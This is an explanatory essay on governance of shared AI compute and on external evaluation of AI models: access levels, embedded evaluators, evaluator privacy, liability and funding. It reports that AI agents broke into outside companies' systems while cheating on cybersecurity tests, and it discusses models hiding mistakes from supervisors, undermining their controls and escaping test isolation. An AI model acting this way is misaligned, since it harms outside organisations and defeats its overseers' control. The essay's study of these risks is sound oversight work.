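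NSF's terms encouraged this concentration. NSF wanted the leaders to come from one institution if possible, and allowed a second only to fill a gap in skills. This makes clear who is responsible, but leaves nobody from another computing centre in the leadership.

There is no evidence that either host has favoured its own machines. The Operations Center is new, and it did not run allocations when NSF announced the award. The concern is that the hosts could favour their own machines later, because the Operations Center will advise researchers on which machine suits them, and a popular machine helps a university win money for the next one.

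NSF also requires it to track the other providers' availability, operational problems and user needs. Some of those providers are likely to compete with its hosts, SDSC and TACC, for future NSF grants, so the hosts could learn about their rivals' weak points before the next competition.

NSF's call for bids has no rule for a host that also supplies computing. Under the call, NSF checks bid reviewers for conflicts of interest and requires the leaders to disclose their other funding. NSF's general award conditions also apply, but such conditions usually cover an individual's finances, and the interest here belongs to two universities. The best protection is that the Operations Center doesn't run the competitions for new machines, so it can't choose its own machines. If SDSC and TACC had been members of MISO, its two-year rule would have kept all five leaders off its board. That comparison is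 somewhat harsh, since universities gain grants and prestige from a busy machine, whereas a power company gains profit.

There is also a strong case for hosts like these. An organisation without any machines would have had to hire from the few centres that know the work, so its experts would still have had ties to the providers, and it would have spent some of NSF's $35 million learning the job. TACC has built portals for research computers for more than twenty years. The two centres have worked together for a long time, and their support staff already know where researchers' jobs tend to fail. Other providers may also find it easier to trust people who run similar machines, especially when something breaks.

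A host with its own machines has to follow the rules it sets, too. If the Operations Center demands an expensive security check, staff at SDSC and TACC will have to carry it out, which should discourage the excessive caution described earlier. SDSC would also survive losing the contract, so its managers can disagree with NSF more freely than managers at a company with a single client could. Their freedom is still limited because NSF supports their machines as well.

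The double role seems a reasonable trade-off for experience while the Operations Center mainly runs a portal and coordinates others. It would be harder to defend if the Operations Center took over allocation without new rules on conflicts of interest.

### What users and donors can influence

The elected User Forum is supposed to be independent, although the Operations Center initially decides how it works. The forum is meant to share good practice and give the Operations Center feedback, but NSF gives it no vote on the rules, the budget or the allocation of computing time. Its members already use NAIRR, so it may pay little attention to people who applied and got nothing.

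*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* sets a higher standard, based on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's studies of irrigation systems, fisheries and forests that communities had long managed together. In the ones that lasted, most people affected by the rules could take part in changing them. The User Forum doesn't meet that standard, though nobody knows whether Ostrom's finding applies to a pool funded by a government agency.

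Private donors have more say. They have seats on the matching committee, and NSF says their technical representatives are directly involved in allocating the donors' resources. NSF doesn't specify whether a company can refuse a project that the reviewers liked. The companies also have their own forum, which NSF attends, and they can send feedback to both NSF's oversight office and the Operations Center. The users' forum reports only to the Operations Center, the body its members are most likely to complain about. NSF could easily fix this by letting the users' forum report to the oversight office as well.

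### Safeguards for a compute pool

Each of the safeguards below works against some of these pressures and leaves others alone.

| Safeguard | Which route it closes, at least partly | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published allocation rules | Suppliers, funders or hosts asking for quiet exceptions | Advice that steers researchers before they apply |
| Appeal to someone outside the operator | A host or supplier influencing a particular decision | Unfair treatment that the researcher never notices |
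| Separate monitoring | Hosts and experts favouring machines they have ties to | Pressure on the monitor from whoever pays it |
| Recusal | Experts and hosts deciding on their own interests | Small teams in which everyone has a conflict |
| Fixed funding terms | Funders threatening to cut money mid-term | Pressure when the contract comes up for renewal |

Published rules are only useful if outsiders can compare them with what happened. NSF wants NAIRR's portal to show who uses the pool, with their fields, institutions and project summaries. It would also help to publish refusals, waiting times and the reasons for moving a project to another machine. A researcher who received time on a slower machine than she requested could then base an appeal on these records. The long-lived communities Ostrom studied had quick, cheap ways to settle disputes. For NAIRR, this might mean a reviewer from a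 third computing centre who answers appeals within two weeks.

Monitoring is probably the most useful safeguard against the double role. Suppose 1,000 applicants have projects that any of the newer machines could run. If the portal recommended machines in proportion to their number of chips, about 550 would go to SDSC or TACC. If 700 went there, the hosts might have a good explanation, such as shorter queues, but a monitor should ask for it. NSF may pay a separate organisation to evaluate NAIRR, and it could give that organisation this job. Bowring's role at PJM shows the value of a monitor who can criticise the operator in front of its regulator. Ostrom's principles suggest that a monitor should answer to the users, or at least not to the operator.

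Recusal works well when a conflict affects one person and one decision. It would be awkward at the Operations Center, where all five leaders have ties to the hosts, and the hosts have more than half of the newer chips. If the leaders all recused themselves whenever a host's machine was an option, they would miss a large share of the decisions. Someone from another centre could instead write and maintain the rules the portal uses to recommend machines.

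Fixed funding terms would limit NSF's own influence over the Operations Center. The Center's funding currently depends on NSF's priorities as well as on performance, and the review after 24 months will help decide how much it gets for the rest of the award. The Center could therefore do its job well and still lose money because NSF's priorities had changed. If the agreement listed the grounds for a cut and required a year's notice, the Center could more easily refuse an improper request from NSF. But limiting cuts would also make it harder to remove a bad operator, so the agreement should still let NSF end the award for poor performance and choose a different operator at the end of the five years.

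## How outsiders test AI models they do not own

An outside evaluator can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, so how much it can find out depends largely on what the developer lets it see. A compute pool, by contrast, can survive the loss of one supplier.

### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose a non-profit wants to know whether a new coding model ever hides its mistakes from the people supervising it. It has written 200 programming tasks that give the model a chance to do this, and has kept them secret. To run the tasks, it needs access to the model, computing power and an isolated environment. Afterwards, it needs logs of what the model did and the right to publish its findings.

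| Part | Who usually owns it | Who can change or withhold it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The developer | The developer, which chooses the version and can end access |
| Tests | The evaluator, unless they are public | The evaluator, though the developer may be able to copy them |
| Isolated environment | The developer, the evaluator or a contractor | Whoever controls its network connections |
| Computing power | The developer or a cloud company | The developer, if it pays or sets usage limits |
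| Logs | Each side keeps its own | Each side, for its own copy |
| Right to publish | Depends on the contract | The developer, as far as the contract allows |

Evaluators have little bargaining power. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluations take place under voluntary agreements, so a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can decline to take part.

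### Testing through the developer's interface

Evaluators commonly reach a closed model through an interface that its developer hosts. A non-profit might send the model 200 tasks and read the replies. If it catches the model hiding a mistake in three of them, it has shown that the model sometimes does this. It can't easily show that customers will get the same model, because the developer could provide one version for testing and sell another. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would reveal nothing about how the model works.

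Finding nothing would tell the non-profit less than it might seem. If the model hides a mistake once in every 1,000 tasks, the chance that 200 tasks reveal it even once is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

The non-profit would need to run about 3,000 tasks to have a 95% chance, and it may not have the time or computing power. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5.

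The developer can refuse to provide more time, a version without safeguards, or the model's written reasoning. It can also, in principle, record every task the non-profit sends. Some developers offer certain customers a service that keeps no data, but Bucknall and colleagues say it is unclear whether evaluators get this service or could check that it keeps no data. The evaluator's secrets are therefore more exposed than the developer's in this setting.

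### How much access is enough

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose defining it with three levels of access, each including everything in the level before.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
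| AL1 ("black-box") | Send prompts, read answers and reasoning, try earlier versions and versions without safeguards | The model's standing instructions, broad topics in its training data, and its safeguards and how well they perform | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 ("grey-box") | Train the model further on the evaluator's own data, and see how likely it was to choose each word | How the developer ran its own tests, and more detail on the model's settings and tools | At least 20 working days |
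| AL3 ("white-box") | Inspect and change the model's internal states while it runs | Full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 working days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significantly more capable releases, and AL3 when the release decision depends on the result.

AL2 would help the non-profit measure rare behaviour. If a task ends with the model answering "yes" or "no" to whether its code has a known fault, the evaluator can read the probability of a false "no" directly, even if it is one in 1,000, instead of repeating the question thousands of times. This works less well for a long piece of code, where a model can hide a mistake in many ways. The probabilities can also help an outsider work out details of the model's design, such as its size.

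AL3 lets evaluators look for signs of behaviour that the model doesn't show in its answers. Charnock and colleagues report that such methods have worked well on models that anyone can download. They wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had piloted AL3 on a closed model, so its value there was still extrapolated from downloadable models.

Charnock and colleagues believe their levels match three standards in the European code, with AL1 as the minimum, but they acknowledge that the code is open to interpretation. They also had to rely on public information about what companies already provide. Still, AL1 requires much more than a week of sending prompts, so adopting just the lowest level would have improved many past evaluations.

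### What deeper access puts at risk

Developers have reason to limit access. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers copies of its language model LLaMA, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses this case to illustrate accidental exposure. The paper draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. RUSI, a British defence institute, published it with support from Google.

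Its centrepiece is the Access–Risk Matrix, which rates how much each of eight kinds of access contributes to each of eight security problems. A rating is high if the access is a main way for the problem to occur, medium if it makes the problem meaningfully easier to cause, and low if it contributes only indirectly. Part of the matrix appears below.

| Access | Theft of the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that continues after the job ends |
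| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sending prompts and reading answers | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | High | Not rated |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Evaluation data and results | Not rated | Medium | High | Not rated |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change a model's internals carries the greatest risk, because someone could remove its safeguards or plant hidden behaviour that affects every later user. They rate sending prompts among the least risky kinds of access overall, although they rate the risk of bypassing safeguards this way as high.

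The ratings are expert judgements, which the paper calls indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. The ratings also don't show how much risk an evaluator adds. Millions of customers can already send prompts to a released model, so letting a non-profit do the same adds almost no risk. Giving it a version without safeguards adds much more, but the matrix has no separate row for that kind of access.

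The paper recommends familiar precautions, such as passwords that expire automatically, protected environments that nothing can leave, and security training. It assigns all the technical measures to developers, and most of the others to developers and evaluators jointly.

Developers and evaluators will also need to agree on what the levels mean. Hurel and colleagues adopt the names AL1 to AL3 from Charnock and colleagues but sort some kinds of access differently. Charnock and colleagues include the model's raw reasoning in AL1, while Hurel and colleagues place it in AL2. A developer could therefore promise "AL1 access" and leave out the reasoning that the evaluator expected. At AL3, Charnock and colleagues would let evaluators work on the model's internals through an interface while the model stays on the developer's servers. Hurel and colleagues instead list full access to the model's weights,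 the numbers needed to copy it.

### Working on the developer's premises

An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can study how a model came to behave as it does. Suppose a coding model has done 100,000 tasks for the developer's own engineers. If it hides a mistake once in every 1,000 tasks, the records contain about 100 cases for the evaluator to find. The evaluator could also test earlier versions to see when the behaviour began, then ask the engineers what they had changed in training. This access exposes the developer's most valuable secrets, including its code, training data and unreleased models. But because the work happens on the developer's premises, the developer can watch what the evaluator looks at and refuse a particular file or interview.

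Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, supports this arrangement. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught that summer's Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. In that incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it wants to do this kind of work, but its point about timing is still a good one, since a model can cause harm inside a company months before customers see it.

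In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match him, with "employee-like access". Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to using outside auditors or evaluators.

#### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The choice was awkward because a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

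On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, had begun receiving employee-like access. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also named SecureBio as an evaluator and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

#### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, another non-profit, will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research will send six people for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for signs that models try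 to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and check whether OpenAI would notice.

The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. This may be the first real trial of something like white-box access to a closed model. But the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

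Apollo has agreed to detailed limits on its access to OpenAI. OpenAI can withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It can't withhold material merely because doing so would avoid embarrassment. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can interview, though Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any other employee who approaches them.

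*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the rules on what Apollo can publish. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for two weeks. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports.

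The right to describe these limits lets readers tell whether evaluators found no problem or were not allowed to look. But it may not help much if employees are afraid to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

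Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

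Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots but argued that they don't fulfil Altman's promise. That seems right, since an ordinary employee doesn't need approval to talk to a colleague. The pilots still go well beyond sending prompts through an interface. It will take time to learn whether they reveal anything new. Even if Apollo's team had started on the day of the announcement, it would not finish until March 2027.

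### Why evaluators need privacy too

Most proposals for outside testing protect the developer's secrets, but the evaluator has secrets too, such as its test tasks. Suppose an older coding model hides its mistakes in 40 of the non-profit's 200 tasks. If the developer saw half of the tasks and trained the model to pass those, it would probably fail only about 20 without being any more honest in real work. The non-profit would then have to write new tasks before it could trust the test again.

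Bucknall and colleagues call this a problem of mutual privacy. Let P be what a party wants to keep private and R what it requires from the other side, with M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator. Both sides have a problem when

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

where ∩ marks the overlap between two sets and ∅ is an empty set. In words, each side needs something that the other wants to hide. The evaluator may need the training data to judge whether a model has truly learned a skill or has only seen the answers. The developer doesn't need the test questions, but it does want to be sure that the evaluator is following the agreed rules. Watching the evaluator at work is the easiest way to check, and it reveals the questions. The RUSI paper recommends recording and reviewing evaluators' sessions to prevent theft, which could have exactly this effect.

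Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Its cars contained software that recognised the official test from details such as the steering wheel's position, and changed how the emission controls worked. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout. The comparison shows what a dishonest company could do, but isn't evidence that any AI developer has done it. The concern has already affected testing. The creators of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set because they worried that questions sent through a company's interface could leak.

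There are good arguments for letting developers see more of an evaluator's approach. After an early audit by METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer could provide much of this help by giving evaluators more access and information, even if the evaluators sometimes have to rediscover what the developer already knows. An evaluator could also describe its general method before the test and keep the individual tasks secret.

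Secret tests are also harder for the public to check, and a bad test can mislead people as easily as a dishonest developer can. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an independent body could accredit evaluators, and that tests in less sensitive areas could be more open. Accreditation seems better for tests that an evaluator plans to reuse, since publishing a test would spoil it.

### A secure environment run by a neutral body

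A neutral operator could keep the developer's model and the non-profit's tasks secret from the other side. Both would be loaded into the operator's environment. The operator would check that each side had supplied what it promised, run the test, and release only the results they had agreed on. The non-profit could run 3,000 tasks without showing them to the developer, then reuse them on the next model. It could also learn whether the version it tested had the same identifier as the one on sale, although proving that customers receive that version would take further checks.

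The developer could still refuse to load the model, or agree to release only an overall score. If the operator can see both the model and the tests, a single break-in could expose them both. A small non-profit could never pay for the loss of a leading model, so the limited-penalty argument applies strongly here. Bucknall and colleagues add that developers would have to give up some control, which may be politically difficult, and that the operator would have to be trustworthy and unbiased.

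Hardware could reduce how much the operator needs to see. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that can run a program while hiding its data, even from the machine's owner. In 2024, Andrew Trask and colleagues at OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, demonstrated this on a small scale. One side supplied a model, the other supplied a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), and the enclave was meant to protect both.

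The demonstration showed that the idea can work for a simple test, but Bucknall and colleagues note that it could only run benchmarks and that the evaluator learned the model's architecture, though not its weights. Charnock and colleagues add that everyone involved had to be online at the same time. Neither account covers how fast the test ran, what it cost or how well it resisted attack, so the pilot is weak evidence that enclaves would work for a leading model.

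Other technical proposals mostly protect the developer. One earlier design requires the developer to read and approve all code the evaluator wants to run. Another approach uses zero-knowledge proofs, which mathematically prove a statement about a model without revealing the model. Bucknall and colleagues found that the proposals they reviewed assumed the developer could see the whole audit.

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, expects tighter security at AI companies to make ordinary outside access harder. It has invited proposals for verifiable tests that don't require such access, though it says these tests would need significant breakthroughs. Its open questions include what the tests would cost for the largest models and how they would handle models that use outside tools.

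A neutral environment therefore seems best suited to fixed tests that models from many developers have to take. It would be much less useful for an investigation like Apollo's, where a surprising record may lead the evaluator to ask for another that nobody had thought to include. The environment's operator would still need money and standing with developers, which government testing bodies might get more easily than a new non-profit.

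### Who answers for a faulty test environment

Testing can cause harm if the isolated environment fails. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models should have had no way to get online during these tests, but the isolation failed. METR was investigating in early October. It had previously documented the Hugging Face incident with Redwood Research, another safety group.

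In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents caused the harm, so OpenAI is the obvious party to hold responsible. Responsibility is harder to assign when several organisations build a test together. The developer supplies the model and decides which safeguards to switch off, but a contractor may design the tasks and a host may run the machines and their network connections. If a model escapes, the developer can blame the contractor's instructions, the contractor can blame the host's network, and the host can say nobody told it how capable the model was.

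The RUSI paper's division of duties doesn't settle this. The paper focuses on people who misuse access and on human or technical mistakes. It mentions models that misbehave on their own but mostly leaves them out, so neither its matrix nor its list of precautions was designed for a model that attacks someone during a test.

Unclear responsibility can also make an escape more likely. Suppose the host's network block fails in 2% of tests and the developer's monitoring misses 10% of escape attempts. If the failures are independent, an attempt succeeds 0.2% of the time. If the developer switches off its monitoring because it assumes the host is handling safety, the figure rises to 2%, making the risk to outsiders ten times higher even though each party may think it has made a reasonable saving.

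One solution is to make the developer liable to anyone the model harms, regardless of who built the environment. Victims would not have to work out which of three companies had made the mistake. The developer knows the model best, can usually afford to pay, and can stop the test by cutting off access. After paying a victim, it could recover money from a contractor or host that had broken its contract.

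A developer that has to pay for an evaluator's mistakes will want to inspect the evaluator's tests and environment, which would weaken the privacy that evaluators need. Making the evaluator pay instead could drive small non-profits out of the work. The RUSI paper lists liability waivers for good-faith research among its suggested contract terms, but it includes them as part of its precautions against people using a model's capabilities to cause harm.

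A separate inspector could reduce this conflict by checking the environment without showing the developer the tests. Before each test, the inspector would confirm that the model couldn't reach the internet and that someone had the authority to stop it. The host would be responsible for the network, the contractor for keeping real targets out of the tasks, and the developer for monitoring the model. A neutral operator could be the inspector unless it also ran the environment. In that case, someone else would have to do the inspection, because the operator would otherwise be checking its own work.

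## Who pays for independent evaluation and how payment affects it

Outside evaluators need money as well as access to a model. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a preliminary study from the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, examined 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. For each evaluation cited on a card, it identified which organisation ran the evaluation and who funds that organisation.

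Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, and outsiders ran the other 166 or so, just over two per card. The same outside organisations appear on several developers' cards, and some of them receive money from developers they help to evaluate. A small group of philanthropic, corporate and government funders also recurs more often than it would if funders and evaluators were matched at random. If one donor pays half of each of four evaluators' budgets and then stops giving, all four shrink in the same year.

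The study covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. A developer can leave an outside test off its system card, and undisclosed payments from developers would make the evaluators look more independent than they are. The study also counts a one-day run of public test questions the same as a month-long investigation, so the 68% doesn't measure how much work outsiders do.

Who pays may also affect which questions evaluators ask. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 release reports from developers and 248 outside sources on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental costs. The developers' reporting was sparse, often superficial, and declining in some areas.

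### How developer-pays can bias a result

Under a developer-pays arrangement, the company whose model is tested chooses and pays the tester. This can bias the published results even if every tester is honest.

The bias can begin with the choice of tester. Suppose one tester would find a dangerous ability 80% of the time and another 30%. A developer that wants good news will hire the less thorough one. It may also hire no one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 25% for having outsiders replicate its evaluations. OpenAI had promised outside testing only if it judged that a release warranted deeper testing, and only when such testing was available and feasible.

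Once hired, the tester wants to be hired again. Suppose it earns $200,000 a year from a developer after costs, and the developer has a 90% chance of renewing the contract each year. The tester can expect nine more contracts on average. If a harsh report lowers the chance of the next renewal to 50%, it can expect only five. The report therefore costs the tester an average of $800,000, although no payment depended on the result.

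Evidence from finance suggests that who pays for an evaluation can affect its result. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

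Access creates a similar dependence without any payment. A tester with an early copy of a model can publish before other testers, and the developer decides who gets early access. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers can boost particular findings by choosing whom to give access and which results to feature on system cards. He thinks they have used somewhat alarming results to their advantage, which makes people suspect evaluators of collaborating with them. This is a commentator's judgement, but it suggests that a tester can be useful to a developer even when it reports bad news.

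Developers can also introduce bias by choosing which results to publish. If a developer commissions five tests and its system card omits the two that went badly, readers see a clean record. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that evaluation reports include the auditor's identity and resources, the scope and methods of the test, how the auditor protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Readers would then know more about each published test, but they still wouldn't know about unpublished ones.

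There is a reasonable case for having developers pay for evaluation. They create the risk, the funding can grow with the industry, and a developer can hire a tester in weeks, while a grant application may take months. Testers also have reputations to protect. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge higher prices, even in a market where most clients wanted leniency.

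### The FrontierMath dispute

In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed around the same time that OpenAI had funded the project.

Critics objected that some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions. Even if it never trained a model on them, it could have used them to check which training methods worked best, which would have given it an advantage over its rivals.

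Epoch admitted it had made a mistake. Tamay Besiroglu, who helped run it, said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding until around the time o3 launched, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. According to Epoch, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and supported keeping a separate set that OpenAI couldn't see. Epoch's lead mathematician believed OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it without running its own test.

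The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had probably used more computing power in its own test, the two tests used different sets of problems, and the public model wasn't the one OpenAI had tested in December, so the gap between the scores doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated. The dispute is better evidence about disclosure, because the funder had a say over when the public learned about the funding, and an announcement that depended on people trusting the test came before that disclosure or at almost the same time.

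### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that changing how testers are paid can change what they report comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, which measured the plant's pollution in three seasons and reported to the state regulator.

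As safeguards, the rules required auditors to renew their certification every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably often skipping measurements.

Duflo and colleagues tested a replacement on 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the regulator approved the changes and had people on the study team. The researchers randomly put about half of the plants under new rules:

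- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

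Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants still under the old rules. The auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, including 73% that were at between 75% and 100% of the limit. Of the colleges' own readings, 59% were over the limit.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' measurements.

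In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. They were more likely to report violations at the plants where the pool paid them, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at comparison plants, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. The dirtiest plants made the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. The estimated effect also depends partly on a few very dirty comparison plants, and capping the highest readings reduces it to 0.14 or 0.11 standard deviations, depending on the cap.

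The researchers tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues expected the parts to depend on each other. Without checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and change nothing. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect, although that comparison wasn't randomised.

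### What carries over to AI testing

Assigning testers and paying them centrally should carry over to AI fairly well, since neither depends on what the tester measures. A fund could, for example, pick a tester at random from those qualified in biological risks, pay it a fixed fee and give the developer no say over the tester's next job. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes only a small number of specialised private evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government agencies. If only two can test for a particular risk, choosing at random changes little. Duflo and colleagues also suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as is probably the case with AI companies.

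The re-checks are much harder to copy in AI evaluation. Gujarat had a legal limit for airborne particles of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a second engineer could measure the same chimney with the same equipment. There is no agreed unit or limit for how often a model hides its mistakes.

A second tester can still run the same tasks on the same version of a model, which would catch anyone who invented results, but small differences would mean little. If a model fails 10% of the time and two honest testers each run 200 tasks, one could easily report 8% and the other 12%. Different prompts or tools could produce a larger gap. Repeating a test also can't show that the first tester chose the right test or tried hard enough to find problems. An accuracy bonus could penalise a tester for finding something the second tester had missed.

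Government institutes are working to make evaluation results easier to compare. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, has guidance for third-party evaluators called *Best Practice*. The guidance advises evaluators to score every model by the same criteria, check automated grading against human judgement, and document each change to their methods. UK AISI, Britain's member of the network, expects shared guidance to help with comparison.

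This first document covers only existing automated tests, mostly of what a model can do. It leaves out tests of how likely a model is to behave a certain way, so it wouldn't settle how to measure hidden mistakes. It also notes that evaluators are often short of money, and leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. A pool that pays a flat fee would need to settle that question, because the tester keeps whatever it doesn't spend.

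Planted faults could partly replace the missing measurement. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which an inspector's employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. An AI fund could commission ten models, each with a known hidden flaw, and mix them in with real assignments. If one tester found three of the flaws and the others each found eight, the fund would have a good reason to drop the first tester. The method works only if testers can't recognise the planted models, and testers who are good at finding artificial flaws may not be good at finding real ones.

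Gujarat also had a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity. A plant that refused an audit risked closure, whereas an AI developer in a voluntary scheme can deny access to a tester it didn't choose. Only the plants most at risk from honest reports reduced their pollution. More honest AI testing may not change much unless bad results have consequences from a regulator or customers.

### Six ways to fund evaluators

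*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) recommends brokering relationships between outside evaluators and AI companies. A broker that also held the money could choose the evaluator. The table compares the main sources of money by who can choose the evaluator and what happens when the money runs short.

| Design | Who pays | Who picks the tester | What happens in a lean year |
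| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled industry fund | Developers that join | The fund | Contributions fall, and members can leave |
| Levy | All developers above a legal threshold | A regulator or a body it appoints | Income may fall, but nobody can leave |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Donors, by choosing whom to support | Grants end, often for several testers at once |
| Government budget | Taxpayers | A public agency | Testing competes with other public spending |
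| Membership foundation | Member organisations | Members shape the tests, and users may run them | Members leave or reduce their support |
| Donated computing credits | A developer or cloud company | The donor | The donor stops, or the credits buy less |

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a pooled fund similar to the Gujarat arrangement. Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for a leading company at the time. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and move them to a different company after a set period.

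Funding would fall if companies built fewer data centres, although the models they had already released would still need testing. If a company's capital spending went from $100 billion in each of two years to $40 billion in the third, its contribution would drop from $50 million to $20 million. With a formula based on a three-year average, it would drop only to $40 million.

Rotation seems less important than who chooses the tester. Gujarat already limited how long an auditor could stay with a plant, but auditors still misreported because the next client also wanted a lenient report. The bigger weakness of a voluntary fund is that a company can threaten to leave, as large members of PJM have. A levy removes that threat and makes reluctant companies pay too, but it requires legislation, and developers would probably lobby over the rate.

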